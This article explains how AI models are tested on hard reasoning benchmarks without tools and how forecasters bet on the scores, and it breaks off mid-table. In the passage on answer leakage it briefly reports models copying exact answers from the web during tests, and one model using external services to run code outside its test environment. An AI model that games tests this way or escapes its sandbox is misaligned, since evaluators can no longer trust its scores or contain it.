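# How AI models perform on hard reasoning tests without tools, and how well forecasters predict it

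## What does it mean to test a model without tools?

Testing a language model without tools means asking it questions while it has no access to web search, code execution or any other outside program. The model has to answer from what it learned in training and what it can work out in writing. Some of the hardest exams for AI take this form. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented the exam's 2,500 questions, written by nearly a thousand specialists. Researchers follow the scores, and other people bet money on when they will pass a given mark.

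A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token is in a text. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until it reaches a token that marks the end. It doesn't look anything up during this process. Its information about subjects such as chemistry or Hebrew grammar is stored in its parameters, a very large set of numbers that its developers adjusted during training until its predictions fitted an enormous body of text.

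A model can use its own output as scratch paper, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that replies directly as drawing its answer y from p(y | x), the distribution of answers given the question x. A model that reasons first draws its reasoning z from p(z | x), then its answer from p(y | x, z), so the answer depends on both the question and the reasoning. It therefore has to generate z as well as y, and on a hard question z can run to many thousands of tokens.

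A tool is any program that a model can call while answering. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there. Common tools are web search, a fetcher that opens web pages, a calculator, and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) explains that a code interpreter lets the model hand computation over to an outside environment and get precise results back.

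A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can compare models on the same work. In a no-tools test, the model may write out its reasoning but may not search, run code or call any other program. The reasoning can be very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports one run of HLE without tools and one with search, page fetching and code, both capped at a million tokens per question, about the length of a very long novel.

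### One question, both ways

Access to tools makes a difference on questions such as "How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 have digits that add up to 27?"

This is easy with a code interpreter. The model has to do little more than turn the question into a program of five or six lines that goes through the numbers one at a time, adds up the digits of each and counts those that total 27. The program finishes in about a second and prints 55,252.

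Without tools, checking a million numbers in writing is impractical, so the model needs a shortcut. It can treat each number as a string of six digits, adding leading zeros where needed, and ignore 1,000,000, whose digit sum is 1. If digits could be any size, there would be 201,376 ways to share 27 among six places, the same as the number of ways to choose 5 things from 32. This includes cases where a place holds 10 or more, which must be subtracted. To count them, the model can reserve 10 for one place and share the remaining 17 among all six, which gives 26,334 ways for each of the six places, or 158,004 in total. Subtracting this total removes each case with two such places twice, so the model must add those cases back once. There are 15 pairs of places with 792 ways each, or 11,880 in total. No further correction is needed, because three such places would require a sum of at least 30.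 The answer is 201,376 − 158,004 + 11,880 = 55,252.

The model can make a mistake at any of those steps. If it leaves out the last correction, it gets 43,372, which looks just as plausible, and without tools it can't run a program to catch the error. But it can use more tokens to check its answer another way. It can split the six digits into two halves of three, count how many three-digit strings give each possible sum, multiply the counts for every pair of sums that add up to 27, and add the results. This also gives 55,252.

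Small changes to the question can determine whether tools help. If it asks for *prime* numbers below a million whose digits add up to 27, reasoning is enough, because any number with that digit sum is divisible by 9, so there are none. If the sum is 28 instead, a programmer changes one character, but a model without tools has no such shortcut and must work through tens of thousands of candidates by hand. Its score on that question would mostly measure whether it can sustain a long series of calculations. OpenAI (2025) made a similar point when it launched its models o3 and o4-mini. It reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, when it could use a Python interpreter. The company added that a computer makes the exam considerably easier and that the score should not be compared with those of models without one.

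### Where the label blurs

The no-tools rule bars the model from using other programs but doesn't limit how many times the model itself runs. A company can run many copies of the model on the same question, have them criticise each other's answers and return the most common one. Li and colleagues describe such workflows, whose cost grows with the total length of the copies' messages. The result still counts as "no tools" because every word comes from a language model.

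Several commercial products work in roughly this way, often under names such as "pro" or "heavy". In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the company reported 88.4% "without tools" for GPT-5 pro on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and said that this version uses parallel test-time compute, meaning several lines of reasoning at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the pro version is the ordinary thinking model in a setting that adds this parallel work. At Google, Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, gave 41.0% on HLE without tools and credited the result to exploring many hypotheses simultaneously. The user sees one answer, and the attempts behind it stay hidden. Such scores are legitimate under the usual definition, but setting them beside a single attempt by another model is a bit like comparing a committee with a candidate. The table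 in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* does this in its no-tools row for HLE, with 48.4% for Deep Think and 37.5% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. (Parallel reasoning need not explain the whole gap, since the two also belong to different model versions.)

Testers also have to decide whether manipulating an image counts as using a tool. OpenAI's o3 announcement treated rotating and zooming an image as tool use, though a person who leans in to read a small label on a chart is hardly using a tool. The choice can affect scores a great deal. On Chartography, a test of reading unusual scientific and financial charts, Anthropic measured 42.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 without tools and 86.2% with an image cropper and a workspace with standard software. About 14% of HLE's questions include an image, so a tester who allowed cropping without reporting it could change the no-tools score there too.

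A test may also cover more than the model itself, because products wrap a model in instructions, filters and sometimes other models. GPT-5 in ChatGPT, for example, includes a router that sends each request to a faster or a slower model. In June 2026 the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a fallback that passes safety-flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback took over in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, some of them from HLE, so a "Fable 5" score from that run is partly an Opus score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted the fallback's answers, but much lower when they marked refusals as failures.

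Even the software that passes messages between a model and a test can change the result. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, Buntz (2026) reported OpenAI's model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. The model scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. The adapter doesn't supply facts or solve puzzles.

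### Reasons for and against taking the tools away

The main reason to test a model without tools is to find out what it can do by itself, which a score with tools can hide. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) turned off search on four benchmarks meant to test web searching, and some models still answered many of the questions. On one of the four, BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% from memory and gained 49.4 points from search, while MiniMax M2.5, which had the best score from memory, gained only 28.5 points. A single score with search would have combined what each model remembered with what it could find. A correct answer without tools cannot come from a search during the test, but it can still come from a page that the model saw in training.

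The more practical reason to test without tools is that the results are easier to compare. Each company has its own search system and can change it at any time; OpenAI warned in 2025 that outsiders might not be able to reproduce its browsing results exactly. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers* (2026) tested five commercial models with and without their makers' own search, and explicitly describes this as a comparison of products. For three of the models, the runs with search also needed a second call to turn free text into the required format, so the difference between one model's results with and without search doesn't isolate the effect of search. Published tables can also mix the two conditions. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) compares models with tools, but where no such score was available it prints the no-tools score with an asterisk, which readers could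 miss. No-tools results still depend on the prompt and the token limit, but fewer other things can vary.

Tools also let a model look up the answers, which testers don't have to guard against when tools are off. HLE asked for questions that a quick search would not settle, but the questions themselves are public, and people discuss them online. OpenAI found that its models could sometimes get exact answers from the web, for instance from blog posts that quote sample problems. It blocked those sites and had another model check every attempt for signs of copying. Anthropic does much the same, and its fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. The company added that restriction after internal tests showed that a model could use external web services to run its own code outside the test environment.

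However, people use these models with tools. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to judge when a search or a calculation would help, and a no-tools test doesn't measure that skill. Zoom created its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* because it believes the official HLE ranking and many others concentrate on models without tools, which leaves the public confused about the best results. Evaluations have also been moving toward tools. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 includes HLE results only with tools. Six of the nine tests currently in Artificial Analysis' overall index allow tools, and they carry 70% of the weight, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

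The objection seems right for someone choosing a product, and for them the score with tools is the relevant one. But that score is a poorer guide to whether models are getting better at reasoning, because it also rises when the search engine improves or when more of the answers leak onto the web.

### Why people bet on the date

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, which has happened to one academic AI test after another. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across a broad range of subjects, was once hard for models, but by the time HLE appeared, the best scored over 90%. GPQA's questions were harder, and its Diamond subset, 198 multiple-choice items in biology, chemistry and physics, became a standard measure. GPT-5 pro set a record of 88.4% on GPQA in August 2025, and 13 months later OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 96.0% on the Diamond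 subset, with every rival in the table above 92%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that HLE was created to address this problem. In the first HLE results, GPT-4o got 2.7%, and the best model, which took only the questions without images, got 13.4%. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved GPQA Diamond and the original HLE to its list of legacy tests and was using a 1,000-question selection called HLE-Diamond, again without tools.

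Given that record, few people doubt that scores on a new test will rise, but they disagree about when. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% on HLE by the end of 2025. They also hoped the test would give scientists and policymakers a common reference point. In their view, a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with known answers, but not the ability to do research independently. Traders can buy and sell contracts on when a model will pass 50% on a named exam, because a published score and its date settle the question. This is a usable substitute for asking how fast AI is improving, which is too vague to bet on.

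Forecasters have to say whether the model can use tools. The makers' forecast of 50% on Humanity's Last Exam didn't specify this. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the record on February 12, 2026 was 48.4%, Deep Think's score without tools. Google DeepMind listed the same system at 53.4% with search and code execution. A contract on a score of 50% would therefore have paid out only if it counted results with tools.

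## How are questions made that are hard for AI but easy to mark?

Testers have to mark thousands of answers quickly and agree on the marks. That rules out much of what experts find hard, such as proofs, essays and research plans, which can take another expert hours to judge. Test makers therefore rely on closed-ended questions, which have one known, short, checkable answer, and look for ones that take rare knowledge or long work to solve. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) kept questions that existing models had failed. Other test makers chose questions that educated outsiders failed, or built the difficulty into the problem itself. Forecasters predicting when a model will pass 50% need to know which method a test used, because it affects where the scores start.

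### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

In January 2026, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers published *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* in *Nature*, describing how they built HLE. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes to attract specialists: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Writers had to supply an answer and a detailed solution with each question.

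Before sending a question to human reviewers, the organisers tested it on leading AI models. Text-only questions went to six models: GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Questions with pictures went to only four, because o1-mini and o1-preview could not read images. A question without answer choices went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Keeping only the questions that chosen models fail is called adversarial filtering.

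People with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then reviewed the remaining questions in two rounds. Phan and colleagues reproduce the reviewers' instructions in the appendix to their preprint. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. They were to give a zero to any question that asked for a proof or an explanation, was about what is ethical, or could be answered by a web search. The organisers expected each review to take three to five minutes. Reviewers did not have to check an answer if that would take more than five minutes, so wrong answers could get through.

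In the second round, organisers and the most careful of the first reviewers picked the best questions using a new scale. They gave low ratings to questions that needed a calculator or a computer program, because the models had neither and the organisers considered that kind of difficulty artificial. About 6,000 questions remained after the expert reviews, and from these the organisers approved the 2,500 public questions and a held-out set, which they keep private to check whether a model has merely learned the public questions.

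The organisers also tested models with and without search to find questions that a search engine could answer. When a model answered a question correctly only with search, a person reviewed the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. Scores hardly changed afterwards.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the public exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, humanities and social science for 9%, chemistry for 7%, engineering for 4% and other subjects for 9%. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options.

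One published sample question is about hummingbirds, which have a pair of small oval bones in the sheet of tendon that attaches a tail muscle. It asks how many paired tendons each of these bones supports. The answer is a number, so it is easy to mark, but finding it requires having dissected hummingbirds or read the work of someone who has. A model that hasn't learned this anatomy can't work out the number by reasoning, though it could get full marks by guessing, since the number is presumably small.

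Even some of HLE's physics questions test something closer to recall than to reasoning. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), researchers took the 144 text-only physics questions with exact answers and removed those that did not need several steps of physical reasoning, such as questions about the exponents in a little-known theory. That left 99, so by their judgement nearly a third of the set did not need such reasoning. A no-tools score on HLE therefore combines recall and reasoning without showing how much each contributed.

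### GPQA used people as the filter

Rein and colleagues, who introduced GPQA in 2023, selected its questions based on how well people answered them. Specialists who had or were working towards a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry wrote questions with four options. A second specialist in the same field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and another specialist answered the new version. Then three non-experts, who had similar training in a different field, tried it. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

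The full collection has 546 questions and the main set has 448. The specialists got 65% right, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised after seeing the solution. The non-experts got 34%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. This is good evidence that searching was not enough to answer the questions, at least for a clever person with half an hour.

A question generally entered the smaller Diamond subset only if both specialists answered it correctly and most of the non-experts got it wrong. Because the same answers were used to select the questions, human scores on the subset overstate the specialists' ability and understate the non-experts'. Model failures played no part in the selection, and GPT-4 initially scored 39%, already above the non-experts. The first scores on HLE were far lower, partly for arithmetic reasons.

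### What the filter does to a score

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 questions every time it tries. The test makers let it try each question once and throw out the ones it gets right. About 900 questions remain, and the model's score on them is zero because of how they were chosen. If the same model takes the test again, it gets about 90 of the 900 right, or 10%.

The apparent rise from zero to 10% is due to chance, since the model and the questions are the same as before. Every question was equally hard, so the filter only removed a random tenth of them. Adding more models to the filter would not help here. If six models each had an independent 10% chance of answering each question correctly, about 531 questions would survive all six, and each model would still get about 10% of them right on a second try.

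The filter makes the set harder for the model when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the model solves half of the 1,000 questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average score of 50%. If the questions it solves on a first attempt are removed, about 50 of the easier questions and 450 of the harder ones remain. On a second run, the model solves about 45 from each group, or 90 out of 500, which is 18%.

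There is a general formula for this. Let p be the model's chance of solving a particular question, m the average of p over all the questions, and V its variance, which measures how much p differs from one question to the next. After a one-attempt filter, the expected score on the surviving questions is

m − V / (1 − m).

In the second example, m is 0.5 and V is 0.16, so the score is 0.18. If all questions are equally hard, V is zero and the filter does not lower the score. If the model solves each question either every time or never, V equals m(1 − m) and the score falls to zero. Real models fall between these cases because they often, but not always, repeat an earlier answer.

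The four models that filtered every HLE question scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. According to the *Nature* paper, these scores are low partly by design, and the accuracy above zero comes from randomness in the models' answers. The organisers could have run the models repeatedly and removed every question that any of them ever got right, but they chose to keep such questions. They also warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%, each with a margin of 0.8 points, so it is uncertain which did better.

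A model that guessed at random among five options on HLE's multiple-choice questions, and got every other question wrong, would score nearly 5%. GPT-4o scored 2.7%. Some questions have more than five options, which lowers the score expected from guessing, but the filter probably contributes too. It favours questions with a wrong option that models tend to choose, and models do worse than chance on those.

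Adversarial filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. If writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950, about 190 sound questions pass the filter. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones pass too, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to about 21%. Human review can reduce it, but HLE's reviewers had only a few minutes per question, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports faulty official answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions.

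### Models in the filter lose more than others

A filter can also change how models compare with one another. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 different models to filter four older language tests. Their method, AFLite, repeatedly trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the examples and discards the examples that the classifiers get right. On one test, which asks whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, while random guessing would score about 33%.

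The filter made the test harder for every model, as intended, but the models' ranking depended on which one had done the filtering. A model did especially badly when it shared a pretrained base with the filter. The filter also kept too many examples on which the human labellers had disagreed. Phang and colleagues suggest that some of the changes in ranking may be noise, because when all scores are close to chance, a few lucky answers can change the order.

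Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why a model is at a disadvantage when its own answers help select the questions. Under HLE's rule for exact-answer questions, GPT-4o's attempt mattered only when all the other models had failed, and it removed the questions that GPT-4o alone had solved. If the scores are based on the same answers used for filtering, including a model in the filtering can lower its score but never raise it.

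The loss was smaller when more models voted. Li drew random panels from stored results on BigCodeBench, a programming test, and kept the tasks that fewer than half of a panel had solved. A member's own vote lowered its score by 4.07 points on a panel of eight models and by 0.39 on a panel of 96. On MMLU questions, under a similar rule, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

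HLE's makers ran the models again for the published scores, so those scores came from new answers, not the ones used to filter the questions. The closest comparison in Li's study is a test in which a panel of models voted on one wording of the BigCodeBench tasks and was then scored on another. Members of an eight-model panel lost 1.24 points. Models that had never voted also lost 0.66 points on average when half the panel came from their own family. Four of the six models that filtered HLE's text questions were OpenAI's, so OpenAI's other models may have started with a small handicap.

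An effect of about one percentage point is small compared with the later gains in HLE scores, but it matters when scores are only a few percent. It also distorts trend lines, because the first scores on an HLE chart come from models that were used to choose the questions, while later scores come from models that weren't. Part of the first jump in scores comes from this difference, so a forecaster who extends the trend from those early scores will overestimate how fast models are improving.

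Questions that one model cannot answer may be easy for another. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. Given only the options, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right one 38% of the time. This is possible because wrong options in law exams often name the wrong authority or state a rule that no statute contains. Ovcharov ran Haiku on each question eight times, with the options shuffled, and dropped the questions it got right five or more times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% of them right from the options alone.

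### Answers that are hard to guess

The more direct remedy is to leave out the options and ask for an answer that nobody would guess. A number or a formula can still be easy to guess. The answer to the earlier question about digit sums was 55,252, which nobody would guess, but the answer to the version about primes was zero, one of the first things a guesser would try.

Glazer, Erdil and colleagues presented FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, in 2024. They asked writers for problems whose answers a solver would have less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing most of the work. Typical answers are very large whole numbers or exact symbolic expressions, which a short program can compare with the official answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the test now has several hundred unpublished problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate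 level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

OpenAI paid for the 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns these problems and can see them and their solutions, except for a holdout set.

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test in physics, with answer formats based partly on FrontierMath's. More than 50 physicists drew on their own research to write 71 challenges, each about the size of a first exercise for a new graduate student, and 190 smaller checkpoints that cover single steps. Each challenge took over 40 hours of expert work on average. The problems are unpublished, and the solutions to all but one of the challenges are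 secret.

In physics, elegant results tend to come out as 0, 1/2 or π whatever the details of the system, so a model can guess the answer without a valid derivation. The physicists therefore looked for quantities that depend on the details, such as a decimal number to several places or a long formula. When a formula has too many equivalent forms to compare reliably, the model has to return a short Python function, which the marking program runs on chosen inputs. If only a yes-or-no question will do, the model gets a group of related ones and must answer all of them correctly. With five questions in the group, random guessing would succeed one time in 32.

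The published example concerns a code that stores two quantum bits in four so that errors become detectable. Each two-bit operation goes wrong with probability p, and the model has to say how close the final state comes to the intended one, on average, after discarding the runs with a detected error. For one of the checkpoints the answer is

1 − (16/75)p² / (1 − (8/5)p + (64/75)p²).

The full challenge leads to a longer formula of the same type, with powers up to p⁵. A model with general knowledge of quantum error detection may well predict that the loss grows with p², but it won't find 16/75 that way. A program can check the formula in moments.

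Zhu and colleagues avoided selecting CritPt's problems by whether a particular model failed them. The best model without tools still scored only 5.7% at launch, so a launch score near zero doesn't by itself show that problems were filtered this way. CritPt's low launch score is stronger evidence of difficult problems than HLE's is, though CritPt has only 70 challenges, so each one is worth 1.4 percentage points.

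Some questions can be marked even if nobody knows the answer in advance. For example, finding the factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems consists of unsolved questions in mathematics for which an ordinary computer can check a proposed solution. This lets writers set questions they can't answer themselves, but it excludes every problem whose solution would be a proof in prose.

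### Difficulty by construction

Logic puzzles give test makers more direct control over difficulty. In a typical puzzle, several people live in a row of houses, and the solver uses clues to work out who has which pet, job and so on. Three houses with three attributes allow 216 possible arrangements, while six of each allow about 140,000 trillion. A program can choose an arrangement first and then write clues that fit it, so the answer is known in advance and the programmer can choose the puzzle's size.

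Making a logic puzzle larger is no longer enough to make it hard for the best models. Researchers at Fudan University and Tencent gave three of these models 200 examples from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and all scored at least 98.5% without tools. Their paper *HyperLogic* (2026) describes a different way to build puzzles, in Chinese, that starts from the text. Students who had taken logic courses wrote short situations, and AI agents rewrote these to make them harder, without working out the answers. For the hardest tier, they added more possible cases than a model can list in its written reasoning, and linked the rules so that a solver could not split the puzzle into small, separate parts.

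The people who write a puzzle may be unable to solve it, so they need another way to find the right answer. Two AI agents from different companies each translated the finished text into formal rules, and logic-solving programs computed the answers. Because two models can misread a sentence in the same way, a human expert then checked both translations. The researchers released a puzzle only if the corrected versions agreed. Without tools, none of seven leading models scored above 16% on the 100 puzzles in the hardest tier.

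*HyperLogic* could set the difficulty of its puzzles without first checking which ones a model failed, so its first scores weren't pushed towards zero by design, as HLE's were. But its hardest tier depends on large searches, which a computer program does well and a model that has to write everything out does badly. HLE instructed its reviewers to mark down such questions.

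## How is an answer turned into a score?

Once the questions are final, software sends each one to the model, finds the answer in the reply and marks it against the answer key. Testers have to decide how to do each step, and some of those decisions change a score by ten points.

### From prompt to mark

The official answer to one HLE question is a formula:

cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))).

The model gets the question along with a standard prompt, which *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* prints in full. The prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Only the answer earns marks. In the example that Phan and colleagues reproduce, the model answered

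cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)).

The two formulas are equal, by a half-angle identity from school trigonometry. For n = 3, both give 1/6. But a program that compared them character by character would mark the answer wrong.

HLE therefore uses a model judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer matches the official one. The judge is o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It receives the question, the reply and the official answer, and fills in a form with the final answer from the reply, its reasoning about whether it matches the official answer, a yes or no, and the confidence stated in the reply. In the example, o3-mini worked through the identity, cancelled a common factor and answered "yes".

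The judge is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for another answer. This stops a fairly weak model from overruling an expert, but it also means a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. The instructions allow "a small margin of error" on numerical questions but don't specify how small. If the key is 3.1416 and the model being tested answers 3.14, one judge might accept it and another might not. In the notes to their Scale AI leaderboard, Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of judge and prompt can change such borderline marks, and they ask other testers to publish theirs.

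### How often do model judges and people disagree?

Model judges are most reliable when the answers are short. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a study based on Korea's university entrance exam, used GPT-5 as the judge. When the official answer was a whole number, a simple matching rule could also grade the replies, and its results matched GPT-5's on 99.31% of 70,431 replies.

Longer answers are harder to score. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a model judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge failed an answer that people passed, for instance because it was right but left out some detail. The judge gave GPT-4o 62.1%, while people would have given it 72.0%. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge tended to be too lenient instead. It agreed with one human reviewer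 89.5% of the time and with another 87.0% of the time.

Part of this is ordinary disagreement between markers. The two Brazilian reviewers agreed on 94.5% of marks. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two people agreed on 95.7% of 235 answers, while GPT-4o as judge agreed with them on 90.2% and 86.0%. HLE's answers are short, so its judge probably does better. But many of those answers are formulas or phrases, so 99.3% may be too high to expect.

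Judging errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose a judge passes a share a of the wrong answers and fails a share b of the right ones. A model whose true score is p then gets

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

If a judge accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of correct ones, a true score of 5% becomes 6.8%, 50% stays the same, and 95% becomes 93.2%. Equal error rates therefore raise low scores and lower high ones. When HLE came out and most scores were below 10%, wrongly accepted answers were the bigger concern. Wrongly rejected answers start to matter more as scores pass 50%.

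### Guessing and luck

Random guessing scores at most 4.8% on HLE but 25% on GPQA Diamond, where every question is multiple choice. A model that knew the answers to a fifth of GPQA Diamond's questions and guessed the rest would score 40%.

Luck also enters through the choice of questions. If test makers had drawn a different set from the same pool, the score would have come out a little differently. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

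√(p(1 − p)/n),

and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on HLE's 2,500 questions. The standard error is √(0.253 × 0.747 / 2,500), or 0.87 points, and the margin is 1.7 points, the same as the published figure. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 90% there has a margin of about 4.2 points. Two models that score 88% and 92% on it could easily be equally good.

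Comparing two models is more complicated, because they answer the same questions. On May 1, 2026, Phan and colleagues' leaderboard listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 46.44% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 44.32%, each plus or minus about two points. The leaderboard's ranking rule counts one model as better than another only if their ranges don't overlap, so these two would tie.

That rule is cautious. Gemini leads by 53 questions, or 2.1 points, and whether that lead is real depends on how many questions only one of the two models solved. If Gemini alone solved 200 and GPT alone solved 147, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.5 points, and the lead would probably be real. If the counts were 600 and 547, the margin would be 2.7 points, and the lead could be luck. Readers can't tell which case applies unless the testers publish results for each question.

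### What repeated runs can fix

Testers can run the same exam several times and average the scores. This reduces the luck in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions. Suppose a model always solves 80% of the questions on GPQA Diamond and solves each of the other 20% half the time. Its average score is 90%, and a single run has the 4.2-point margin above. Averaging ten runs cuts that to 3.0 points. A thousand runs would cut it only to about 2.8, because the exam would still have 198 questions.

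Artificial Analysis repeats questions where repeating helps most, running HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions once but its 40 hardest CritPt physics problems five times each.

The choice of questions hardly matters to someone betting on a score, because the contract will settle on this particular exam. The remaining luck is in how the model answers, and it may be small. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran seven AI systems five times on questions from nine other benchmarks. When they sent the questions directly to the models, two runs got the same mark on the same question 96.9% of the time. At that rate, luck would move a score on 2,500 questions by about half a percentage point either way. Models are probably less consistent on HLE, because it is harder than most of those benchmarks and models have to guess more.

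No number of repeats will reveal a wrong answer key or an over-strict judge, because every run has the same fault.

### One attempt or several

Testers can also use repeated attempts to measure different aspects of a model's performance. If a model answers a question correctly in eight out of ten attempts, its pass@1, the chance of success on a single attempt, is 80%.

Testers use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model made m attempts and c were correct, the estimate for that question is

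1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With eight right answers out of ten, every group of four contains at least two of them, so pass@4 is 100%.

The stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts are right. It is estimated as C(c, k) / C(m, k), which here is 70/210, or 33%. The same ten answers can therefore give a score of 33%, 80% or 100%, depending on the measure. Testers score a whole test by averaging the chosen measure over all the questions.

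A high pass@k can be hard to use, because somebody has to recognise the right answer among the k attempts. Pass@k also rewards guessing. On a question with five options, blind guessing gives a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@4 of 59%.

Majority voting collects many answers from the model and submits the most common one, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. This works well when the model's mistakes are scattered. If the model reaches the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over dozens of wrong ones, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right one. But if a single wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick that one, even though a single attempt would be right 40% of the time.

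### Easy questions, every time

Google DeepMind released a test in November 2026 that shows how far apart these measures can be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The researchers tested 18 models.

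The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which gives credit for at least one success in four attempts. On family pass^4, which requires a model to get all four variants right across repeated attempts, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra was the best of the five, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

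The top models could solve these tasks, but not every time. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did on text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of the wrong answers came from misjudging positions, directions or paths, and 23% from miscounting objects.

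The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This makes the test trickier than a typical set of easy questions, so these failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. The selection can't fully explain the failure rates, though, because GPT-6.2 Astra wasn't one of the five models. With only 136 families, the margin of error on a family score of 85.8% could be as much as six points.

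Reliability matters most when a model has to complete many steps in a row. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 23 steps without a mistake less than half the time.

### Does the model know when it is wrong?

HLE's testers prompt the model to give its confidence in each answer so that they can also measure calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model gets about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence right.

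Testers first sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They square these gaps, average them with each bin weighted by its number of answers, and take the square root. The result is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. For a made-up model that answered 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap in points |
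|---|---|---|---|
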